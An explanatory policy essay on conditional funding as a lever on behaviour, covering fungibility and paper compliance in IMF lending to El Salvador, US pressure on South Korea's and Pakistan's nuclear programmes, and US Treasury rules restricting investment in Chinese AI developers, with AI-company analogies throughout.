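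Politics may also affect the conditions themselves. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a 2026 Boston University policy brief, finds that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with less stringent conditions. A favoured borrower could therefore have a good record of compliance because the lender had asked for little.

### Fungible money and compliance on paper

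Even a funder that is ready to enforce its conditions can fail if it monitors only how its loan is spent. Money is fungible: one dollar can replace another. A loan can pay for a permitted activity that the recipient would have funded anyway, which frees the recipient's own money for a forbidden one.

Suppose an AI developer plans to spend $1 billion on safety research and would like to spend more on training. A foundation gives it $1 billion on condition that every dollar goes to safety research. The developer spends the grant as promised and moves its own $1 billion to training. An auditor would find no misuse of the grant, although the developer does no more safety research than it had planned and trains a larger model.

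The foundation could require the developer's total spending on safety to reach $2 billion, or limit the size of the training run directly. Both conditions apply to what the developer does with all its money. A grant for safety research would free some of the developer's own money only if the developer had already planned to spend money on that research.

The IMF partly avoided this problem in El Salvador. A rule against spending IMF dollars on Bitcoin would have had little effect, because the loan supports the general budget and the government could have used it to pay salaries while buying coins with tax revenue. The IMF instead limited how many coins the state held, whoever paid for them. The later exception for donated coins brought back the need to trace money.

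Cristosal, a Salvadoran human rights organisation, has proposed ways to make that tracing more reliable. It wants the government to publish the donation contracts and name the donors, including the people behind any donor companies. It also wants officials to check whether each donor could afford the gift and to trace the coins' earlier movements on the ledger (Méndez, 2026, *Cristosal exige transparencia sobre donaciones de bitcoin*). In September 2026, the IMF said it expected no new coins beyond documented donations. The next day, the government's Bitcoin Office announced that the country had acquired another coin.

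A recipient can also satisfy the wording of a condition while defeating its purpose. Cristosal accuses the IMF of prioritizing formal compliance and not looking closely enough at what happens afterwards. Its main example is a commitment to strengthen the independence and anti-corruption role of the Court of Accounts, the body that audits the Salvadoran state. Cristosal argues that the court still lacks political independence and points out that it has published no audits in the past three years. Cristosal is a critic of the government, but anyone can check its claim about the audits.

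Compliance in form only is attractive because a government that passes a law and then ignores it gives up much less than C, while a lender that checks only whether the law exists will still record success. Precise wording makes this problem worse in one respect, because the easiest things to check are often documents. An AI developer could publish a required safety test on time and then release the model regardless of the results, so a lender that cares about the release has to write a condition about the release itself.

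### What studies of loan conditions have found

In the 1980s, aid agencies began to shift from paying for projects such as roads and dams to paying governments to change their policies. Dollar and Svensson, in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000), used a database of 220 reform programmes to test whether success depended on politics inside the borrowing country or on donors' effort.

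Domestic politics mattered for whether programmes succeeded. A few measures of donor effort were also correlated with success, but this correlation disappeared once Dollar and Svensson allowed for the possibility that a programme's prospects affect how much effort donors make. For example, if a lender assigns more staff to countries where reform is already going well, programmes with more staff will succeed more often even if the staff make no difference.

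This is the strongest evidence that lenders cannot produce reform by working harder at it, but it does not show that conditions are useless. Dollar and Svensson compared reform programmes with each other, so they did not test what the same governments would have done with unconditional money, or with none. The correction they used also tends to make estimates less precise, so they could have missed a small benefit from donor effort.

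In *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014*, Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016) used archival records of the IMF's lending to identify the conditions in its programmes. They found 55,465 across all programmes in those thirty years, or about 1,850 a year, according to their summary for the politics site Good Authority. Many were structural conditions, which aim to change how an economy works, for instance by privatising state companies or deregulating labour markets.

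The study tested the IMF's claim that it had become more flexible. In 2014 Christine Lagarde, then the IMF's managing director, said of structural adjustment, "We do not do that anymore." Kentikelenis told the University of Cambridge that the IMF had increased its push for market-oriented reforms in recent years. The count does not measure whether borrowers complied or whether the reforms worked, but it suggests a problem for enforcement, because a lender with many demands has more reason to overlook a breach of any one of them.

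The IMF's own assessment of its programmes is more favourable. Its *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019), the first comprehensive review of its lending since the global financial crisis, examined how programmes performed between September 2011 and the end of 2017. It found that three-quarters of them fully or partly achieved their objectives, such as restoring growth or a country's ability to pay for imports and foreign debts. It also found that overoptimistic economic forecasts had made success less likely.

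Independent research is less positive. According to *Adjustment without Accumulation* (Rinner, Gallagher and Ray, 2026), the academic literature shows, with some exceptions, that IMF programmes have had limited success in reaching their economic goals. The paper describes their social and environmental effects as ambiguous to negative.

The two verdicts differ partly because the IMF compared results with a programme's objectives and counted partial successes, while many academic studies estimate what would have happened without the programme. A country can meet its objectives without the programme's help, for example because export prices rose. The IMF was also evaluating its own programmes. Neither verdict is much evidence of whether borrowers obeyed a particular condition. El Salvador's programme could easily count as a success on growth and reserves, although the government twice broke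 the limit on Bitcoin.

The IMF has since begun another review, which concentrates on how to design programmes under high uncertainty and whether they provide enough money (IMF, 2026). It surveyed governments, its own directors and mission chiefs, companies and civil society groups from autumn 2025, and held a public consultation in March and April 2026. It does not appear to have published its findings yet.

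### Why the effect of a condition is hard to measure

Governments choose whether to ask for a loan, and lenders choose whom to lend to and on what terms. Researchers call this selection, and it can make loan conditions look more or less effective than they are.

Suppose 100 governments sign loans that require a reform. Sixty already planned to carry it out and do so. The loan persuades five of the other forty. The lender can truthfully report that 65% of its borrowers reformed, but the condition changed the behaviour of only 5%. The lender can also raise its success rate without changing what any country does, by asking for easy reforms or lending only to willing governments.

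Comparing borrowers with countries that did not borrow creates the opposite problem. Countries usually turn to the IMF when they are already in trouble. If they grow slowly afterwards, the crisis may be to blame, and a simple comparison would make the loan look harmful even if it had helped.

Assigning conditions by lottery would solve both problems, but no lender is going to do that. Researchers instead look for something that affected which countries got a loan, or how strictly the lender treated them, but had no other influence on the result. A government's friendship with the United States may not meet this standard, because it can bring trade and military aid as well as easier loan terms, and these also affect the economy. Researchers using the same data can therefore reasonably disagree about the size of the effect.

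The same doubt applies to El Salvador's decision to end Bitcoin's legal tender status, because nobody can observe what the government would have done if it had not needed the money.

### Governments that already want the reform

The evidence best fits the modest claim that conditions mainly help governments that want to change. Dollar and Svensson note that many earlier case studies of lending for policy reform reached this conclusion. In the model, a government that benefits from a reform has a C of zero or less, so it complies even if nobody would punish a breach.

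A loan condition can make a difference even when the borrower already wants to do what it requires, because people within a government disagree. Suppose a finance minister wants to cut a fuel subsidy and parliament refuses. If a lender then makes a loan conditional on the cut, rejecting the cut means losing the loan, and some opponents may change their votes.

The political scientist James Raymond Vreeland argues in *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003) that governments seek out IMF conditions partly to gain leverage over domestic opponents and push through unpopular policies. If he is right, borrowing governments welcomed some of the conditions that look like foreign demands.

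Vreeland does not regard this as a benefit to the public. He finds that IMF programmes lower economic growth and shift income towards the better-off, and both effects hurt the poorest. A minister who uses a lender to defeat parliament may be pushing through a good reform or protecting friends from the costs of reform, and the loan condition helps equally in either case.

The same mechanism could work inside an AI company. If a chief executive wanted longer safety testing but the board feared losing customers to a rival, the chief executive could accept a loan that required the tests. The board would then have to weigh the delay against losing the loan. That threat would still need to be credible, because directors who expected a waiver would have no reason to change their minds.

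Some economists have concluded that lenders should rely less on conditions and more on selectivity, lending only to governments likely to reform anyway. This would avoid many broken promises and probably waste less money. Selectivity offers little to a funder that wants to stop a determined recipient from building something, because a selective lender would turn away the borrowers whose behaviour it most wants to change.

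## Aid and credit used to stop nuclear weapons programmes

In the 1970s, South Korea and Pakistan were secretly trying to acquire nuclear weapons. A selective lender would have avoided both countries, but the United States put conditions on its aid and credit to make them stop. South Korea gave up the plant it needed to make bomb material about five months after the first formal American request. Pakistan built a bomb, and it received American aid for most of the 1980s while doing so.

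### What South Korea wanted to buy

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea, began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s. The United States had decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 soldiers from the country, and Park doubted that the Americans would protect him in a crisis (Burr, 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, a collection of declassified documents).

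Nuclear bombs can use plutonium, which forms in the fuel of ordinary power reactors. A reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel. South Korea arranged to buy a small reprocessing plant from France and described it as a training facility. American officials calculated that a year of uninterrupted operation could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

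South Korea was also building nuclear power stations, which cost far more than the French reprocessing plant. It wanted American credit for Kori-2, its second American reactor. The Export-Import Bank, the US government agency that finances exports, had asked Congress to approve a $132 million loan and $117 million in other credits and guarantees, according to Habib, Vest and Lord's *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a set of State Department memos from the summer of 1975. The French company had spent only about $4 million on the plant by then.

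The condition came from Congress. On 24 June 1975 Thomas Rees, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the bank, wrote to its president, William Casey. Rees warned that the subcommittee would probably find it "most inadvisable to proceed with the financing" unless South Korea committed itself not to acquire a reprocessing plant under its exclusive control. Casey had already agreed to give Congress 25 days' notice before signing. This made the threat more credible, because American diplomats could not waive the condition when South Korea resisted.

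Canada was selling South Korea a CANDU reactor, but would export it only if South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The National Assembly ratified the treaty in March 1975, according to Yoon (2008) in The Korea Times. The weapons programme continued despite the ratification.

Canada also demanded a veto over the reprocessing of fuel from its reactors. In July South Korea accepted a similar American veto. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff, which advises the US president, wrote that this veto rested on a "tortured interpretation" of an existing agreement. South Korea now legally needed its suppliers' consent to reprocess fuel from its American and Canadian reactors, so the French plant had lost much of its civilian value, though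 it remained valuable to a government prepared to break its agreements.

### From refusal to cancellation

In August 1975 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, approved a formal request for South Korea to cancel the plant. Ambassador Richard Sneider delivered it to the science minister on 23 August. On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, rejected the request, and Sneider warned him that South Korea was jeopardising the Kori-2 loan. Lho refused again on 23 October. South Korean officials offered to let Americans inspect the plant and asked why Washington had not objected to a much larger one in Japan.

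The threat to the loan had therefore produced no visible result after two months. Habib and Lord (1975) gave two reasons in *Korean Reprocessing*, a memo to Kissinger dated 18 November. South Korea appeared to think the United States was bluffing, and it believed it could buy nuclear technology elsewhere. French companies were already discussing the sale of two power reactors. In the compliance formula, these beliefs correspond to an unlikely penalty and a good outside option.

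The memo recommended addressing both beliefs, and Kissinger approved a tougher approach on 2 December. Sneider would now say plainly that the United States would withdraw its request to Congress for the $249 million, and warn that future nuclear cooperation was at risk. The plan ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts or threatening the security relationship.

Washington also asked the other suppliers for help. Canada postponed signing its nuclear agreement with South Korea (Han 2023, *The Failed Plan*, a peer-reviewed history). France did not break its contract but had told American officials it would accept a Korean cancellation if the French company recovered its costs. In a cable that December, the State Department explained that the United States was not trying to keep French companies out of the Korean market for reactors and fuel. France could therefore cooperate without expecting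 to lose that business to Westinghouse, the American company chosen to build Kori-2.

Sneider presented the terms to Prime Minister Kim Jong-pil on 9 December. Kim promised nothing, but South Korean engineers showed interest in American technical help. By the end of the month, Park had indicated that he would shelve the plant while the two governments negotiated, and had put off signing with France for six months.

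Canada's deadline added to the pressure. On 14 January 1976 Deputy Prime Minister Nam told Sneider that his government had come a "long way" towards reversing its decision but needed more time. According to the State Department (1976) cable reporting the conversation, his main worry was that Canada might refuse to sign on 26 January. Sneider replied that the simplest solution was to cancel the French contract. American experts arrived on 22 January and offered help with reactor design, fuel fabrication and safety on condition that the contract was cancelled.

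Canada signed on 26 January after learning that South Korea had shelved the plant. Han dates the cancellation to 29 January, whereas Yoon reports that South Korea postponed the purchase indefinitely, which would have made the plan easier to revive. The French sale did not go ahead, and Han finds that Park halted the weapons programme around the end of 1976. Burr notes that serious concerns about South Korea's nuclear activities emerged again later. Kissinger had therefore been too optimistic when he agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", as reported in History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

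### How much the money contributed

Historians disagree about why Park gave way. Han credits the coordination with Canada and France and the offer of cooperation on nuclear energy. He disputes several scholars' view that Park traded the programme for continued American military support, because he finds no such exchange in the declassified documents. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, by contrast, argues that South Korea's nuclear ambitions, especially after 1975, led the United States to threaten to break the alliance.

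Han's case is strong against the claim of an explicit bargain but weaker against the idea that the alliance influenced Park anyway. In August 1975 James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary, told Park that a Korean effort to acquire nuclear weapons was the only thing that could undermine the two countries' political relationship. Park could understand that warning without a formal threat. Some records of the decisive winter were also still closed when Burr published his collection, so the absence of a bargain from the available documents does not prove that there was none.

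The United States had good reason not to threaten the alliance openly. Park had said in June 1975 that South Korea would develop nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection, so threatening to remove that protection would have given him more reason to want a bomb. Cancelling a reactor loan would have hurt South Korea without making it less safe from the North.

The loan probably mattered, but mainly as part of a larger threat to South Korea's nuclear power programme. South Korea resisted while only the American credit was at risk and gave way once the Canadian reactor was at risk too. But in the same few weeks, the Americans made their warning explicit, took it to the prime minister and offered technical help. The documents cannot show how much each change contributed, or whether Park would have held out despite all of them if American soldiers had not been defending his country.

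### Pakistan and the nuclear aid laws

France was selling a reprocessing plant to Pakistan at the same time. American officials knew about the sale, but a December 1975 memo published by the National Security Archive argued that South Korea's covert programme and location justified continued strong efforts there. When Kissinger wrote to the French foreign minister about Pakistan in early 1976, the minister saw no reason to stop the sale, according to the summary of the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). France withdrew from the deal in 1978.

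Congress had meanwhile begun to write nuclear conditions into foreign aid law. The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred most American economic and military aid to countries that imported or exported uranium enrichment technology without full international safeguards. Enrichment, the other main route to a bomb, raises the share of the type of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 applied a similar penalty to countries that traded in reprocessing technology, and to any country other than the five recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device.

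Ordinarily, a president who wants to punish an aid recipient has to decide to stop payments. The amendments reversed this default, so that aid stopped unless the president found grounds for an exception. The president still judged the evidence, however, and Congress could always change the law.

Pakistan also had a way to make a bomb without France's help. It was building a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, using centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate types of uranium. It bought the parts from companies in several countries. In April 1979 President Jimmy Carter's administration concluded that Pakistan had broken the Symington conditions, and it cut off most aid.

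The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The United States wanted to arm the Afghan resistance, and the supply lines ran through Pakistan. Carter offered Pakistan $400 million, which its ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 President Ronald Reagan's administration agreed to provide $3.2 billion over six years, and Congress authorised an exemption from the Symington Amendment for Pakistan. Pakistan had not given up enrichment, but it had become so useful to the United States that it could demand aid anyway.

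### The Pressler certification

In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which applied only to Pakistan. It barred American aid unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of Pakistan acquiring one.

The Pressler amendment set a late threshold, although it looked strict. The Symington conditions applied when a country imported enrichment equipment, years before it could have a bomb, whereas the Pressler condition depended on whether Pakistan already had one. Pakistan could therefore enrich uranium, design a weapon and make its components while a president still argued that it did not possess a device. The president who made this judgement also wanted to keep the supply route open.

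Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, issued the certificate every year through 1989. Soviet troops finished leaving Afghanistan in February of that year. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and the aid stopped. Pakistan's nuclear work had advanced, but the timing suggests that the United States also enforced the condition because it needed Pakistan less.

By then the condition could do little because Pakistan already had the enrichment plant and the knowledge to build a weapon. It kept both rather than give them up for aid that the United States might suspend again. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Pakistan tested its own on 28 and 30 May, knowing that the Glenn Amendment would bring further sanctions. The United States began easing those sanctions within months and waived the rest in September 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

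The United States had reasonable grounds for continuing to aid Pakistan in the 1980s. The Soviet occupation of Afghanistan was an immediate problem, and cutting off aid would have endangered the Afghan resistance without necessarily stopping Pakistan's bomb programme. The aid may also have discouraged Pakistan from testing a weapon, but Pakistan's restraint in the 1980s is weak evidence of this, because it also refrained from testing for eight years after the aid was cut off, until India tested.

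### The countries that never started

The political scientist Nicholas Miller finds in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other countries from starting one. He argues that cases like Pakistan's, which make sanctions look useless, are misleading because when the threat of sanctions works, none are imposed.

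The argument depends on which cases are counted. Suppose twenty governments that depend on American support consider building a bomb, and the threat of losing that support dissuades fifteen. The other five go ahead because they want the bomb most or need the support least. The United States punishes all five, and none of them stops. Anyone who counts only those five cases will find no successes, even though the threat dissuaded fifteen of the twenty governments. This selection effect makes the threat look less effective than it is, whereas selection can make IMF conditions look more effective than they are.

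Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014), Miller tests whether US sanctions policies deter countries from seeking the bomb. He compares how often countries pursued nuclear weapons before and after the United States adopted the policies, and whether countries that depended on the United States behaved differently from the rest. He reports that dependent countries have been less likely to seek the bomb since the late 1970s, and that deterrence largely accounts for the decline in proliferation over time.

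Miller also makes an exception for some programmes already under way. He concludes from case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat can stop them if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. South Korea fits this description, since Habib and Lord thought it had mistaken the American position for a bluff. But it gave way in January 1976, before Congress passed the Symington Amendment, so its case supports Miller's point about dependence more than his claim about the aid laws.

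### Objections to Miller's argument

The most serious objection is that other changes in the same years could have reduced the number of new programmes without any threat to aid. The NPT came into force in 1970, and from 1975 the main nuclear exporters began to agree on rules for sensitive sales. Miller's comparison between countries that depend on the United States and those that do not partly answers this objection, because a general change should have affected both groups. But dependent countries often have US military protection too, and may therefore have less need for a bomb. If that protection became more reassuring after the 1970s, it would produce a similar pattern.

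Another weakness is that only a couple of new programmes have begun since 1980, so reclassifying one country could noticeably change the estimated effect. It is often unclear when a programme began. In November 1975, even American officials with access to secret intelligence disagreed about South Korea. Most believed that Park had a weapons programme, but the State Department's science bureau thought he might not yet have firmly decided to acquire a weapon.

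Deterrence also depends on whether governments expect the threat to last. Reviewers in a roundtable from ISSF, a forum on international security, largely accepted Miller's account of sanctions, which Julia MacDonald called convincing. But another contributor asked whether Congress can keep up its activism on nuclear weapons now that the parties are so polarised. Pakistan's exemption raises a similar doubt, because other governments could see from it that a useful ally might escape the penalty.

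Miller's argument is a good reason not to judge a restriction only by cases where a government defied it. His estimate of how much proliferation the sanctions prevented is less reliable, because nobody can observe the programmes that governments decided not to start.

### What separated South Korea from Pakistan

| | South Korea, 1975–76 | Pakistan, 1979–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the United States | Relied on it for defence, reactors and credit | Also had support from China and Gulf states |
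| What it needed to build | One large plant, under a contract that outsiders knew about | A secret enrichment plant |
| Suppliers | France, which was willing to lose the sale | Companies in several countries |
| American priorities | Stopping the bomb also protected the alliance | Supplying the Afghan resistance came first |

All four conditions favoured the United States in South Korea, so that case cannot show which one mattered most. Pakistan's two routes to the bomb offer a better comparison, because they involved the same government and the same patron. The French reprocessing plant was large, known to outsiders and available from very few sellers, and Pakistan never got it. Centrifuge parts were sold by many companies and were much easier to buy quietly. France's withdrawal blocked the plutonium route for years even though Pakistan had not agreed to stop. This suggests controlling a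 supplier can work where pressure on the buyer fails. Whether AI developers depend on a comparable bottleneck is a question for later.

The United States had less control over Pakistan's enrichment programme, but it also did little to use the control it had. The 1979 aid cut-off had lasted only eight months when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan changed American priorities, too short a time to learn whether Pakistan would have given in. Miller (2019) recommends that policymakers consider putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes with a country, and that they reward a bargain promptly, for example with export credits. The United States did both in South Korea, where it offered cooperation as soon as Park began to give way. It gave Pakistan aid before securing nuclear concessions, in return for help against the Soviets in Afghanistan.

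## Government limits on investment in foreign AI

The American aid laws of the 1970s withheld government money. Since 2 January 2025, the United States has also restricted private money by barring Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum computers. Lawyers call this an outbound investment rule because it applies to money leaving the country. The rule can affect a Chinese developer only by taking away some of its possible investors.

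President Joe Biden ordered the restrictions in August 2023, and the U.S. Treasury set out the details in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies* (2024), usually called Part 850 after its place in the Code of Federal Regulations. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much broader version, but Part 850 stays in force until a final replacement takes effect.

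### Who the rule binds and which deals count

Part 850 applies to "U.S. persons". Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) explains that these include American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. An American partner at a Singapore fund can therefore break the rule by using a position of authority to approve a deal that would be illegal for an American investor, even if the fund has no American money.

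American companies must also take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies they control from making prohibited investments. If those foreign companies make investments that are allowed but must be reported, the American company must report them.

The rule covers purchases of shares or of rights to acquire them later, joint ventures, and new operations built in China. It also covers some stakes in foreign funds that invest in Chinese technology. A loan counts if the lender can convert it into shares or gets rights like an owner's, such as a portion of the profits. An ordinary fixed-rate bank loan usually does not count.

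The rule applies only if the company receiving the money is a "covered foreign person", which roughly means a company that has close ties to mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau and does work on the rule's list. A company can have those ties through its headquarters, place of registration or majority owners. Some holding companies elsewhere also qualify, if covered Chinese companies in which they have a stake account for most of their revenue, profit or spending. A Chinese developer can therefore still be covered if its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands.

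### What is prohibited and what only needs reporting

Part 850 sorts AI investments by the purpose of the developer's system and the amount of computation used to train it, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The table compares the text of the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* with the October 2026 proposal.

| The developer's AI system | Part 850 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
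| Designed only, or intended, for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Designed for military, intelligence or surveillance use among others | Must be reported | Prohibited |
| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or control of robots | Must be reported | Prohibited |
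| Trained with more than 10^23 FLOP | Must be reported | Prohibited |
| None of the above | Outside the rule | Prohibited |

The biological limit is lower because a model trained on genetic or protein sequences can be much smaller than a general model and still help design dangerous organisms.

An investor who makes a reportable deal has 30 days after it closes to notify the Treasury. The developer already has the money by then, so the requirement lets officials track where American capital is going but does not stop it. The U.S. Treasury's new proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, which is fewer than five a month across both AI and semiconductors.

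### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, a week before the rule took effect. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it learns from. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

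V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so N is 37 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The training compute for DeepSeek's V3 was 33 times the US reporting threshold and about a third of the prohibition threshold. An American who bought a stake in a developer whose largest model was V3 would have had to report the deal but could have gone ahead, provided none of the prohibited uses applied. If DeepSeek had used the same amount of compute to train a model mainly on biological sequences, the investment would have been illegal.

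An investor who used all 671 billion parameters as N would get about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the rule banned the deal.

Investors can easily do this calculation for a finished model if the developer publishes the figures, as DeepSeek did. A start-up raising money for a model it has not yet trained is harder to classify. Its investor could ask for the planned model size and amount of data, then check them against the chips the start-up expects to have. For example, 2,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would together do about 4 × 10^24 operations in sixty days, well under the limit of 10^25, but would pass the limit after about 145 days. The investor would therefore also want to know how long the start-up had rented the chips for.

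An investor may not know what a start-up will do with the money it raises. Part 850 mainly judges a share purchase by what the investor knew, or should have known, when the deal was made. If the start-up later trains a larger model than anyone had planned, the original purchase does not become illegal, but the next funding round is a new deal. The rule refers to how a system "is trained", so it is debatable whether it covers a model that exists only as a plan. A careful investor would treat a firm plan to exceed 10^25 operations as a reason not to invest.

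### What an investor has to know

An investor breaks the rule only if it knew, or had reason to know, the facts that made the rule apply to the deal. Being aware of a high probability that those facts exist counts as knowing. Failing to ask about them also counts, because the Treasury expects a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" before the deal. It considers whether the investor questioned the company, searched public and commercial databases, followed up warning signs and obtained written assurances in the contract.

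This standard prevents investors from avoiding the rule by staying ignorant, but it also makes the start-up an important source of evidence about itself. A Chinese developer has reason to give an American investor a low estimate of the size of its future training runs. The investor wants the deal and has little reason to challenge the estimate beyond what the rule requires.

An investor who learns only after closing that a deal was covered has 30 days from that discovery to report it.

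### The exceptions for passive investors

Part 850 lets Americans buy publicly traded shares, including shares in Chinese AI companies, and invest through registered mutual funds. They can also put up to $2 million into a foreign fund as a limited partner, an investor who supplies money but does not run the fund. A limited partner can invest more if the fund promises by contract not to use that partner's money for covered deals. Commitments already binding when the rule took effect are exempt.

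An investor loses several of these exceptions if it gains more influence over the Chinese company than a minority shareholder normally has, for example through a board seat. Dechert explains that the Treasury is concerned about the benefits that come with American capital, such as management help and access to networks of customers and experts. A shareholder who buys on a stock exchange does not provide these benefits.

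An American pension fund may therefore buy a large holding in a listed Chinese developer, while an individual may not put $100,000 into a private one that has trained a model above the limit. This distinction makes sense if American expertise matters more to a young company than American money, but it makes less sense as a way to restrict frontier training, where developers mainly need very large sums. Two Chinese model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Americans who could not have joined a private round can buy their shares.

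The contractual exception has the same weakness as a restricted grant, because money is fungible. A fund can promise not to put an American's dollars into an AI developer and then invest other investors' dollars in the same developer.

### Penalties and the first fine

The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The Treasury can also force an investor to sell its stake. Wilful violations can lead to criminal prosecution.

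On 7 October 2026 the Treasury announced its first penalty under the Outbound Investment Security Program, a $200,000 fine imposed in July on Amidi, the American parent of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play. Amidi had not reported that a Chinese fund it controlled had invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The fine was more than twice the investment and a little over half the maximum penalty. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the investment itself seems to have been legal. The Treasury did not specify why the deal was reportable, but Legal 500's *Treasury’s First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) suggests that the category for AI that controls robots fits best.

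The Treasury found Amidi's deal through its own market monitoring, not through a report from Amidi, which suggests that even a small investor has some chance of being caught. One public fine in 21 months is too little evidence to estimate that chance.

A fine alone may not deter a large investment. Suppose a fund expects a $15 million profit from investing $10 million in a prohibited developer. The maximum fine is $20 million. If the fund thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being fined the maximum, the expected fine is only $2 million. Most American investors will probably obey anyway, because a forced sale could wipe out the profit and a fund with a public violation would struggle to raise money from pension funds and universities.

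Whether an investment is restricted can depend on what counts as developing an AI system, as an earlier case shows. In April 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million round in Manus, a company then based in Beijing that makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. The Treasury reportedly contacted Benchmark about the deal, according to Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025). Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, so it was debatable whether Manus had "developed" a covered AI system. The Treasury has announced no penalty against Benchmark.

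### What Congress changed in December 2025

Members of Congress had been trying to address American investment in Chinese technology since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 18 December 2025, gives the US outbound investment programme its own statutory basis. The programme previously rested on an executive order, which a later president could have withdrawn. O'Melveny's *New Law Refines Scope of Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025) describes broad bipartisan agreement.

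The act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the list of countries. This will probably make little difference, because sanctions already block most American investment in these countries. The Treasury also considers that Venezuela no longer qualifies, since Maduro's government is gone. Russia could become an exception, as KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that Trump waived sanctions on Russia after a diesel deal, days before the Treasury published its proposal.

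The act also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which fly at least five times the speed of sound, to the list of technologies, and lets the Treasury add others. It keeps the basic approach to debt, covering loans that give the lender rights like a shareholder's. The Treasury has proposed explicit exceptions for bank lending and for underwriting, in which a bank briefly buys new shares to sell them to the public.

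Congress allowed the Treasury to publish a database of covered foreign companies but did not require one. The Treasury does not plan to publish a list for now, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A list would save investors from each repeating the same research, but they might assume that start-ups missing from it were safe, and a developer could avoid it by setting up a new company as soon as its old one was listed. Under the proposal, investors with a signed deal could instead ask for the Treasury's opinion. The Treasury would not have to answer, and a favourable answer would not protect the investor from a later penalty.

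The act directs the Treasury to look for deals that investors failed to report. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) puts the authorised funding at $150 million a year for two years, compared with about $45 million for the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money. If the administration requests less or Congress appropriates less, the Treasury will have to enforce a broader rule with fewer investigators than the act envisages.

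These changes have no effect until the Treasury issues new regulations, as Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) explains. Congress gave the Treasury until 13 March 2027 to issue them.

### The proposal to ban investment in any Chinese AI developer

The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026 and asked for comments by 7 December. The proposal would abolish the computing thresholds, the tests based on use and the reporting category for AI. It would bar Americans from making covered investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, however small or harmless the system. The proposal calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to use that term, so the term does not limit the ban to very capable models.

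The act did not require such a broad ban. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) notes that Congress let the Treasury set technical limits for both prohibited and reportable AI, and predicts that the choice of a flat ban will draw substantial comment. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's explanation that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". The Treasury adds that military and civilian uses have become harder to separate.

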